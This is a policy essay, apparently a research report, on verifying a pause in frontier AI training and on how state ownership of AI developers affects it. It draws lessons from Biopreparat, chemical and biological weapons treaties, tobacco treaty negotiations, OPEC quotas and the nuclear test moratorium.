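*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies secret data centers as the hardest problem in checking an agreement. Satellites can find the large ones without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

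Nobody had tried to hide the sites in that test. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if it tried. Drones and aircraft would capture more detail than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. It could also put a site on a military base, which already has guards, a large power supply and buildings closed to outsiders. A private company would need the government's help to do that.

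Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied clusters of sixteen H100s, roughly the largest that MIRI would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty American homes. It draws this power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing time. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and very few of the larger ones have such a steady load. British Columbia's power company used related methods against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

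A developer that broke the agreement could hide a computing cluster behind the meter of a much larger factory, and officials would then have to visit sites to find it. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes now. Larger training runs would be harder to hide. Completing 10^27 operations at one site within two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty American industrial sites are large enough to disguise that much power use.

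However, Parshall was mainly concerned with private cheats, and the method, which depends on cooperation from power companies, is a way for a government to police its own country. When a private company violates a pause that its government signed in good faith, the government wants to catch the company, and its efforts help foreign inspectors. But if a state-owned developer cheats, the inspectors have to rely on electricity records from the state they suspect. That state could falsify the records or generate the power itself, a possibility that Parshall leaves for later work.

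Inspectors would then depend on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best means of detecting covert projects. Training a frontier model has involved many people. Baker and colleagues used the credits in developers' papers to count 287 contributors to GPT-4 (not including Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The people who build and maintain the data centers would add to those numbers.

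Employees of private companies can resign and speak in public. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, when he left Anthropic and warned about the race towards self-improving AI (Wagman, 2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). Companies also try to keep their staff quiet, but breaking a confidentiality contract usually risks a lawsuit, while revealing classified information is a crime. A state project could also rely on a small group of vetted employees and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of whistleblower programs and expect automation to reduce the number of people who know what the project is doing.

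Customers provide another check on private developers. A company that secretly trains a better model makes the most money by selling that model, and outsiders test the models that companies sell. A government can benefit from a model it never releases, for example by using it to break into foreign computer networks.

### When inspectors could learn too much

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse thorough inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that a country must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers itself. Suppose foreign inspectors need to see 90 percent of a country's large clusters to be confident that it has stopped training, but its generals will let them see only 70 percent. The two governments might then fail to agree on a pause even if both prefer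 it to a race. Better instruments narrow this gap by reducing the share that inspectors need to see. Keeping military work in other facilities also helps, because the generals will then let inspectors see more of the clusters.

Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organizations protecting his regime. The location of AI chips could be a similar secret if the armed forces depended on them, because an enemy who knew it could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring devices that report on a chip's work without revealing its location. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues more broadly that new tools could show compliance without exposing state or company secrets. If such tools worked, ownership would matter less, because even a secretive government could accept them.

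Until then, state ownership would probably make this tradeoff worse. A government that owned a leading developer would want it to serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies, perhaps from the same buildings, which would give the government more reasons to keep foreigners out. Private developers do secret government work too, but a company with many civilian customers is more likely to have sites where inspectors would find nothing of military value.

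In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which technologies states can limit without running into this problem. They consider how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Nuclear power is a favorable case, because an inspector at a power plant learns little about the rest of a country's army or industry. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are nearly identical and the technology is integrated throughout the armed forces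 and the economy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI, and that nothing in the economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. They also think even very imperfect checks could work if each side preferred joint restraint to a race.

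The commercial models of 2026 weaken the first part of that argument. In its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government treated a company's products as a security risk. The companies trying to build superintelligence sell the models they develop along the way, so inspectors could not distinguish the superintelligence project from the ordinary business by looking at what the models do.

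Other countries could still tell a frontier training run from other computing by its size. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centers, and a cap on all large runs applies whatever the model is for. Their argument is therefore stronger for a pause than for a ban on military AI. It would be weaker, as they acknowledge, if developers could spread a run over many small sites or get the same result with much less computation. Integration would still complicate verification in either case, because a data center capable of a frontier run may also be handling a bank's records or an army's intelligence reports.

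A government could reduce that difficulty by building a separate project on its own site, with no customers and no other work. If it nationalized an existing company and kept selling the models, the company would be as entangled with the economy as before. But a separate project without customers would not be in public view. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe assume that rivals will notice major advances because private companies develop AI publicly.

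### How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a state using an apparently civilian organization to break an arms agreement. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In between, it founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise making vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make them, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and some of its managers were military officers. By the late 1980s it probably employed at least 30,000 people at several dozen sites.

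The cover worked because vaccines and biological weapons require much of the same equipment. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and research on either requires dangerous microbes. Most employees knew only about their own part of the work. The convention had no inspectors, and a government that suspected a violation could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

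In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments were suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Moscow kept to that story until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the program in more detail. By the time Pasechnik defected, the program had run for about fifteen years and involved tens of thousands of people. A large staff makes a leak possible, but the leak may come too late for a pause meant to last five years.

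Inspections did not settle the matter. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Alibek, one of the hosts, later described how they had removed evidence and tried to use up the visitors' time. The experts left convinced that they had seen an offensive weapons program, but they could not prove it. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, and some took place in 1993 and 1994. Inspectors saw only the civilian half of the program, and the arrangement then broke down, largely because Russia would not open its military biological sites.

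State ownership made some of Biopreparat's concealment easier. It had no shareholders or independent auditors, and the government that hired its scientists also decided whether they could travel. But the Soviet state owned nearly all industry and censored the press, so we can't tell from this case how much was due to state ownership and how much to dictatorship. An American state-owned developer would still face courts, journalists and an opposition in Congress. Biopreparat's work was also easier to hide because its scientists could grow a weapon from a tiny sample in common equipment, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of scarce chips that inspectors can count.

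### Private chemical plants and the 2001 protocol

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows that international inspectors can work in private companies. It covers nearly 5,000 industrial sites, most of them commercial. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out 241 industrial inspections a year. At most plants, inspectors give several days' notice and stay for no more than a day. They check the plant against its government's declaration, and the company can protect information the inspectors do not need.

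American chemical companies helped to design this system. They advised the negotiators and let officials practice inspections in working plants from the late 1980s. They also had a commercial reason to support the convention, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Their trade association warned that the United States could lose $600 million a year in exports if it did not join.

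Private ownership still caused delay. Congress had to pass a law giving inspectors access, with a procedure for getting a warrant when a company refuses. International inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until 2000, three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The same law lets the president refuse a surprise inspection of any site in the country on national security grounds.

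A state committed the worst known violation since then. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its program, which a government research center ran. The organization's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017. Routine visits to chemical companies would not have prevented that. Those visits work well partly because most chemical companies don't want to make weapons. AI developers do want to train better models, so inspectors would be checking companies with a direct interest in breaking the rule.

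Biotechnology companies were less welcoming to inspectors than chemical companies were. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefense work and companies' confidential information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, because a small sample of a microbe might give a competitor a product that had taken years to develop. Harack and colleagues count the risk to trade secrets among the main reasons that the convention still has no formal verification system.

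AI developers probably have more in common with those drug companies than with chemical manufacturers, because their most valuable asset is a model's parameters, which a thief can copy onto a few hard drives. A government that owned the developer could overrule managers who objected to inspections for fear of theft, but the parameters would then be a state secret, which the government might guard even more closely. The American government had its own secrets to protect in 2001. That September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same.

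How hard it is to verify a halt at a state-owned developer therefore depends partly on conditions the government could set when it buys the company. It could keep the training sites unclassified and away from military work, continue publishing the accounts that private investors would have demanded, and give employees a legal right to talk to foreign inspectors. It could also hold trial inspections before an agreement exists, as the chemical weapons negotiators did. Those trials would not require state ownership and could begin in private data centers.

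## Do governments resist international limits on industries that pay them?

A government may not want to pause AI development even if it can halt its developers and prove that it has done so. Owning shares in a developer gives it a financial reason to refuse, but so does the tax it collects from the industry, which it receives with or without shares. The effect of state ownership on its willingness to pause therefore depends on how much a stake adds to the interest it already has.

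### What a stake adds to tax revenue

The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. If a developer makes $100 in profit, the Treasury gets $21 and the shareholders have a claim on the other $79. If the government owns 5 percent of the shares, it has a claim on $3.95 of that $79, for a total of about $25. If it owns 50 percent, its claim is $39.50 and its total is $60.50. In general, with a tax rate t and a stake s, the government's share of profits is t + s(1 − t).

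The 5 percent stake that Altman reportedly suggested would raise the government's financial interest in profits by about a fifth. Sanders wants the government to take 50 percent through compulsory share transfers, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). A stake of that size would almost triple the government's interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money for most of their history, so for now the value of their shares matters more than their profits. In June 2026, PYMNTS put OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, or about $1.75 trillion together. If a pause halved that value by cutting the growth investors expect, the government would lose about $44 billion on a 5 percent stake in both companies and about $440 billion on a 50 percent stake. The smaller loss would be under 1 percent of the roughly $5.2 trillion the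 federal government collects each year, and the larger one more than 8 percent.

The Treasury would lose tax revenue from a pause even if the government owned no stake, because investors pay tax on their gains when they sell. If the owners of half the shares would eventually have paid 20 percent on those gains, halving the companies' value would reduce tax revenue by about $87 billion, twice the loss on the 5 percent stake. This figure is rough, since some investors bought recently and have gained little, but it leaves out the rest of the industry. Nvidia alone passed $5 trillion in market value in October 2025, and a pause would also hurt builders, power companies and the pension funds that own their shares. A government that cares about growth therefore already has many reasons to dislike a pause.

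A small stake might matter more politically than fiscally. Intel's shares rose so much after Washington bought in that the White House called the deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers". By July the holding was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). If a pause made the government's AI shares fall, newspapers would report it the next morning, whereas nobody can see the tax revenue that a pause would lose over the next decade.

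Some of the plans would also pay dividends directly to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut that payment by about half to help close a budget gap. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to restore it. If Americans received a yearly check from AI companies, a president who wanted a pause might face similar opposition.

An owner could also have a financial reason to support a pause. Developers spend billions of dollars on each generation of models, largely because their rivals do. If they all stopped at once, they could keep selling their existing models and save much of that money. An owner that wanted cash soon might welcome this, but one that hoped for a much larger company in ten years would not.

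### Japan's part in the tobacco treaty

The best evidence on how money affects a government's negotiating position comes from the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first treaty negotiated under the World Health Organization (WHO). Only some of the governments at the talks owned cigarette companies. Negotiators met six times between October 2000 and February 2003 and decided by consensus, so a country that wanted weaker wording had a good chance of getting it.

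Japanese law required the government to keep a large stake in Japan Tobacco, the world's third-largest multinational cigarette company. The government owned 67 percent until March 2002 and 50 percent after that. In *Health treaty dilution*, Assunta and Chapman (2006) reviewed 96 documents from the negotiations over the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control and interviewed nine people to find out what Japan had asked for. Japan's delegates asked to delete text at least 35 times. They also used the word "appropriate" at least 34 times in their proposals, usually to make an obligation optional. The word appears 62 times in the final treaty.

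The first draft of the tobacco treaty would have banned the terms "light" and "mild" on cigarette packs. Japan Tobacco opposed the ban, and the Japanese government proposed "appropriate measures" to stop the terms from misleading smokers. The final text forbids misleading labels and says these may include "light" and "mild", so each government decides whether to ban those terms. Pictures in health warnings went from compulsory to optional. Japan also wanted to delete the article on companies' legal liability, and under the final text governments need only consider passing laws on it.

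Japan sent 7 delegates to the first session of the tobacco treaty talks, most of them from the health ministry and none from the finance ministry, which oversees Japan Tobacco. It sent 20 to the last session, more than any other country, with equal numbers from the two ministries. Japan ratified the treaty in 2004, and a senior official wrote that it could comply without new laws or spending. *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* reports that by February 2020 Japan had not implemented any of the treaty's policies at the highest level, and gives the government's stake in Japan Tobacco as the likely reason.

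Assunta and Chapman make a strong case that Japan weakened the treaty, but their case that it did so because it owned shares is weaker. Derek Yach, who had run WHO's tobacco program, told them that Japan resisted binding rules on business in general, including those on food and medicines. A foreign ministry official said that many countries could never have ratified a stricter text. Both explanations could be true alongside the financial one.

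The United States and Germany are a bigger problem for the ownership explanation. According to Global Health Watch, they joined Japan in opposing a total ban on tobacco advertising, though neither government owned a cigarette company. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (Weishaar, Collin and colleagues, 2012) found in the industry's internal documents that private companies also lobbied against the treaty. At WHO's public hearing before the talks, the privately owned British American Tobacco used the word "appropriate" fourteen times, compared with eight for Japan Tobacco.

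Even in Japan, the state's dividends from Japan Tobacco, around 130 billion yen a year, are much smaller than the roughly 2 trillion yen a year that national and local governments have recently collected in tobacco taxes. The government sold some of its shares in 2013 to pay for earthquake reconstruction and now owns a little over a third, but cigarette packs still carry no pictures of diseased lungs. This suggests that the shares were not the main obstacle to stricter rules.

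### A monopoly inside the Chinese delegation

China's government owns China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes nearly all the country's cigarettes. The company's managers also run the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates the industry. Tobacco supplied 8 percent of China's fiscal revenue in 2002, and 49 percent in Yunnan province, according to *China's position in negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Huang, 2014).

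China's tobacco monopoly had its own representative in the national delegation, which surprised the other countries. At the first session he objected to the word "devastating" in a sentence about the consequences of smoking. One of the monopoly's officials reportedly called a health official "traitorous" for supporting tobacco control and said that tobacco paid a tenth of the man's salary.

Before the second session, China's cabinet, the State Council, told the delegation to work for the treaty's success and not to quibble over wording. China then became more cooperative, and Huang reports that observers considered it the least vigorous of the treaty's four main opponents, behind Japan, Germany and the United States. This is good evidence for the view that state ownership could help a pause, because the government with the largest stake in the industry could still overrule the company when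 its leaders wanted to be seen as responsible.

But they only partly overruled it. At the end of the last session, the monopoly refused to accept picture warnings covering at least 30 percent of the pack, and the Chinese delegation had to reopen the negotiations. The monopoly had also organized its own team to study the treaty and sent 128 recommendations to the rest of the government, which adopted 51 of them, according to The Examination's *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*, an investigation based partly on a book the monopoly published about its campaign. The monopoly's staff later helped check the Chinese translation and claimed credit for dozens of changes, such as replacing "shall" with a weaker word in the article on indoor smoking.

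The monopoly did even better after China ratified the treaty in 2005. It got a seat on the committee in charge of carrying it out, and its parent ministry chaired that committee. China still has no national ban on indoor smoking. In August 2020 the head of the monopoly visited the leaders of Chongqing, a municipality of 32 million people that was about to pass a ban. The law Chongqing adopted the next month let restaurants, hotels and bars keep smoking areas. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of adults using tobacco fell from 34 to 23 percent worldwide but only from 27 to 26 percent in China.

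In a report that The Examination obtained, researchers at the Communist Party's own training school wrote that tobacco revenue "makes it difficult for the government to let go" and called this the fundamental reason for the delays. They recommended ending the monopoly. In 2022 the monopoly's taxes and profits brought the government 1.44 trillion yuan ($213 billion), about 7 percent of government revenue and nearly as much as it spent on defense.

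AI developers provide nowhere near that share of US federal revenue. To provide 7 percent of it, or about $365 billion a year, through corporate tax alone, they would need annual profits of around $1.7 trillion. If the government also owned 5 percent of them, they would need $1.5 trillion. If it owned 50 percent, they would need $600 billion, which is more than four times what Apple earns. The US government could therefore afford a pause now more easily than the Chinese government could afford to lose its revenue from cigarettes. If the developers grow as much as their investors hope, a pause will become harder to afford, and this would happen much sooner if the government owned 50 percent of them.

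Tobacco also differs from AI because it offers no military advantage. If people in China smoke less, Japan does not become more powerful, and a government that breaks the tobacco treaty mostly harms its own citizens. The talks therefore show what governments do when money is the main reason to resist. With AI, governments would also fear falling behind a rival, and that fear could easily outweigh a few billion dollars in dividends. But they might be more afraid of an AI catastrophe than they were of lung cancer, which kills slowly and mostly later in life.

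### Thailand and the rules for state-owned tobacco companies

Thailand's government has owned the country's main cigarette maker for decades, yet it has adopted some of the strictest tobacco laws in Asia. In 2019, Thailand became the first country in the region to require plain packaging. During the tobacco treaty talks, it saw a chance to lead other countries, according to *State Support*, a commentary on how governments sustain global health campaigns.

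Thailand's finance ministry manages the state tobacco company, while the health minister chairs the committee that sets tobacco policy. By law, no one whose ministry or agency has a potential conflict of interest can sit on that committee. In 2012 the cabinet also forbade officials to accept anything from the company, including draft policies and invitations to study visits. The health ministry excludes the company from meetings on tobacco control (GGTC (2025), a center that monitors the industry's influence on governments). In China, one ministry was responsible for both the growth of the tobacco industry and the treaty meant to shrink it.

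This separation was not the only factor. In 1990 an international trade panel ruled that Thailand had to let in foreign cigarettes but could restrict how companies sold them. A ban on advertising then hurt newcomers like Philip Morris more than the state company, whose brands Thai smokers already knew, so strict rules protected the government's own business for a while as well as public health.

In November 2008 the treaty's members recommended much the same separation to all governments when they adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, named after the article that protects health policy from the industry. The guidelines call on governments to treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other, keep the officials who manage it away from tobacco policy, and leave its representatives out of delegations to treaty meetings. They also recommend that governments that do not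 own a tobacco company avoid investing in one, and that those that do make sure their investment does not stop them from carrying out the treaty.

The guidelines only encourage governments to do this, and China has largely ignored them. Tobacco executives joined its delegation at every later meeting of the treaty's members up to 2021. CGTN's *State Council reform to tackle role of big tobacco in policy-making* explained that a government reorganization was supposed to reduce the industry's role in policy. But Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) recommended that China ban industry representatives from the bodies that make tobacco policy and replace its text-only warnings.

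Public health researchers draw different conclusions from cases like these. Some think the conflict of interest is unavoidable and that governments should sell their tobacco companies. Others think the right institutions can contain it, and cite Thailand as an example. A smaller group sees state ownership as an opportunity, because a state can tell its own company to pursue almost any goal, including selling less. Nordic alcohol monopolies do try to limit the harm from drinking, and in 2007 Vietnam capped how much tobacco leaf could be grown for its domestic market. But Vietnam was also investing heavily in tobacco production and planned to export the surplus. No government seems to have told its cigarette company to work towards closing.

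At least 17 countries own all or part of a tobacco company, according to The Examination's *The public-health dilemma of state-owned tobacco companies* (2025), and many more used to. Selling these companies has usually gone badly for public health. Private buyers usually advertised more, cut prices and lobbied harder against regulation. In several former Soviet countries, smoking rose sharply after governments sold their monopolies without first passing effective tobacco laws.

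Comparisons across countries do not settle whether ownership matters. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the government's ownership of the national cigarette company among the reasons Ethiopia took eleven years to ratify the treaty. But a report summarized by FinChannel found no clear difference in health policy between countries with and without large state tobacco companies. That comparison is crude, since the two groups also differ in wealth and political system, but the finding is consistent with what the United States and Germany did during the talks.

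The same separation would be easy to copy for AI, but Washington has so far done the opposite. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares, decides which chips American companies may sell to China, and issued the June order against Anthropic's models. If it also acquired shares in AI developers, the officials enforcing a pause would work for a department that was losing money because of the pause. Congress could give the shares to a separate fund and keep that fund's managers out of any pause negotiations.

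### Oil producers that ignored their own limits

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began setting formal production quotas in 1982, when its members mostly owned their oil industries. Between 1970 and 1980, Algeria, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela had nationalized much of the oil that Western companies had been producing. Most of these governments could therefore have complied with the quotas by ordering their own company to limit production.

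OPEC members seldom kept to their production quotas. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Colgan compared the quotas with monthly production from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole produced too much 96 percent of the time. Iran had the best record and still exceeded its quota in 72 percent of months, while Algeria exceeded its quota in every month. On average, the nine main members produced 10 percent more than they had agreed to, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's entire output in 2009. When a member stayed under its quota, the cause was often a strike or an accident.

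Overproduction alone is a weak test, because OPEC could set its quotas low, expecting members to exceed them. The Council on Foreign Relations was more persuaded by another of Colgan's tests, in which changes in quotas explained less than 2 percent of monthly changes in production. OPEC members also used up their reserves no more slowly than comparable non-members. Colgan concludes that OPEC is not really a cartel and survives mainly because membership brings political benefits, such as international prestige.

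Some economists disagree. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017) studied oil production from 1970 to 2014 and estimated that OPEC's market power wasted between $105 billion and $163 billion, because expensive wells elsewhere produced oil that cheaper wells could have supplied. OPEC's members include the countries with the cheapest oil, so at least one of them must have been limiting production. That may have been mostly Saudi Arabia acting in its own interest, a possibility Colgan allows for. Saudi restraint would not mean that the other members kept their promises.

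These OPEC governments had the power to keep to their quotas, and other countries could see that they were not doing so. Colgan used US government estimates of each country's output, because members that exceed their quotas have a reason to underreport. Control and verification were not enough to make members comply, because OPEC had no good way to punish them and each one earned more by selling more.

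OPEC's quotas exist to keep prices up, so a member that cheats takes some income from the others but does not threaten them. That is why OPEC could survive 10 percent overproduction for decades. A pause could not survive similar cheating, because a single forbidden training run might give one country a large lead. Governments would watch each other more closely than oil ministers do and respond to violations faster. But they might respond by abandoning the pause, whereas most of OPEC's members stayed.

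### Why Texas could limit private producers

OPEC's founders modeled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that limited oil production by private companies for about forty years. After prospectors found the huge East Texas field in 1930, so many people drilled there that the price of a barrel fell from about a dollar to as little as ten cents. The commission ordered producers to cut back, but many ignored it and some overturned its orders in court. In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling, a founder of a company that later became part of Exxon, sent the National Guard to shut the field down. Federal judges ruled that he had exceeded his authority.

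Smugglers then moved the illegal "hot oil" at night, sometimes through hidden pipes. The limits began to work only after the Texas legislature gave the commission clearer powers in 1932 and Congress banned the shipment of hot oil across state lines in 1935. From then until 1972, the commission told producers each month how much they could pump.

Texas did not own the oil companies, but it earned taxes and royalties from their oil. This gave it a reason to support the limits, since a smaller amount of oil at a dollar a barrel brought in more than a much larger amount at ten cents. The OPEC governments had the same reason. But Texas also had a legislature, courts and a federal government that could make everyone obey, so its limits were effective even though the companies were private. OPEC had no equivalent, and state ownership did not make its limits effective. Governments could not expect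 another state's police to enforce a pause on AI, so they would have to rely on threats such as trade sanctions or resuming the AI race.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Industry in the end resisted the Montreal Protocol of 1987 least of any treaty. It limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. After chemists warned about them in 1974, DuPont argued for more than a decade that the science was too uncertain to justify strict rules.

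In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, because they cost more and no customer would choose them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont now said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. A limit would make CFCs scarce and expensive, and DuPont expected to be ahead of its competitors in selling substitutes. Even so, in early March 1988 it refused to stop making CFCs altogether. It agreed to a full phaseout later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

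The ozone negotiations also allow a small comparison between state and private ownership. France opposed deep cuts, and its main CFC producer, Atochem, belonged to the state-controlled oil company Elf Aquitaine. Britain also opposed them, although its producer, ICI, was private. West Germany and the United States, whose producers were also private, pushed for stronger limits. This pattern is consistent with state ownership making a government more reluctant to accept limits, but Britain's opposition shows that a government could be just as protective of a company it didn't own. The American government made money from the phaseout, because Congress taxed CFCs from 1990.

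During a pause, AI developers could partly replace frontier training by selling existing models, adapting them for hospitals or factories, and making them cheaper to run. The company with the best model when the pause began might do very well, because no competitor could overtake it. An adapted model may serve a business customer almost as well as a new one, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a more capable system than its rival has. The country in second place would have the most reason to object.

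CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales. Google's advertising income could similarly carry it through a long pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little income besides what their models earn. A government that wanted AI income without depending too heavily on frontier training could therefore buy shares across the economy, including in the hospitals and factories that would keep using existing models during a pause.

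## Do state laboratories resist limits on their own work?

The managers of a state-owned AI laboratory could oppose a pause even if the laboratory sold nothing. The US government owned the sites of its two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and paid for their work, though the University of California managed them. Several of their directors spent years arguing against a complete ban on nuclear tests, even though they earned no more when they tested more bombs.

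### Why laboratory directors wanted tests

Designers wanted tests because, for most of the Cold War, no computer could reliably predict whether a new bomb would work. In most modern designs, a small fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion explosion, which may fail if the first is slightly too weak. AI developers have a similar problem predicting what a larger model can do, and the surest way to find out is to train it.

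Tests also helped the laboratories keep their staff. In July 1978 the US energy secretary, Schlesinger, sent the White House the laboratory directors' views on a proposed three-year test ban. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger* (1978), he warned that even three years without tests would make it hard to keep good designers. He wanted "tangible assurances" that testing would resume, and money to restart it. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the Livermore laboratory in the 1980s, found that young designers earned their colleagues' respect by taking a bomb through a test.

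Presidents found it hard to dismiss such warnings because few other people knew enough to contradict them. Two laboratories designed every American nuclear weapon (Federation of American Scientists, 1978). Their directors also seemed impartial. Harold Agnew ran Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979 and later ran a company that built reactors. He told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that officials were more suspicious of him in industry. At a national laboratory, he said, "Everyone knows you have nothing personal to gain." He had used that credibility to help persuade President Kennedy to put electronic locks on warheads, against the wishes of the armed forces. A president might likewise trust the head of a nationalized AI developer more than the head of a private one, whether the advice was to stop or to continue.

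Laboratory experts could also influence what the armed forces asked for. In July 1958, members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, wanted the Pentagon to order more "clean" bombs, which produce less radioactive fallout. According to notes published by ICAAD, a human rights group, they planned to bring the laboratory directors to a meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to make the case.

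### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments first agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in 1958, when fallout was alarming people around the world. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March. On August 22, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year, starting on October 31, if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Lewis Strauss, who had just left the chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him this was a victory for the Russians. Eisenhower replied that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future", according to a record in Burr and Montford (2003), *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, and then their laboratories stopped.

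Opponents of a permanent ban argued mainly that the Soviet Union could cheat. Experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Teller, Livermore's director, replied that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. A ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters, the volume of a cube 100 meters on each side. Many advisers doubted that anyone would dig one. Teller had an interest in showing that cheating was possible, but the physics was sound, and a small American test in Mississippi confirmed it in 1966.

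A second argument about cheating was wrong, and secrecy delayed its correction. An Air Force office that monitored foreign tests concluded from new data that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes resembling bomb tests than the experts had thought. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that catching small tests reliably would require inspecting about 1,715 events a year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. Soviet scientists and some in the Air Force disputed the numbers, but the work was so highly classified that it took several years to find the mistake, which outside seismologists might have found sooner.

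By the summer of 1961 the American and Soviet governments were both considering new nuclear tests. A panel of American scientists saw no urgent need for them, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed. Kennedy said in early August that the United States should resume testing "fairly soon". That week he also approved larger nuclear experiments inside the laboratories, with yields up to one ton, according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Nikita Khrushchev in July that new tests would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues and told him to leave politics to the politicians.

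The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. Kennedy wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which was at least 100 kilotons, but the American test produced only 2.6 kilotons. The two countries held more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet explosion of 50 megatons, far larger than any practical weapon needed to be. Laboratory pressure made the moratorium harder to keep, but the rivalry between the two leaders and their desire to look strong probably did more to end it.

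### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

Kennedy still wanted a complete test ban, mainly to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, but the negotiators failed to agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, while the United States asked for eight to ten and was privately willing to settle for five. On August 5, 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground.

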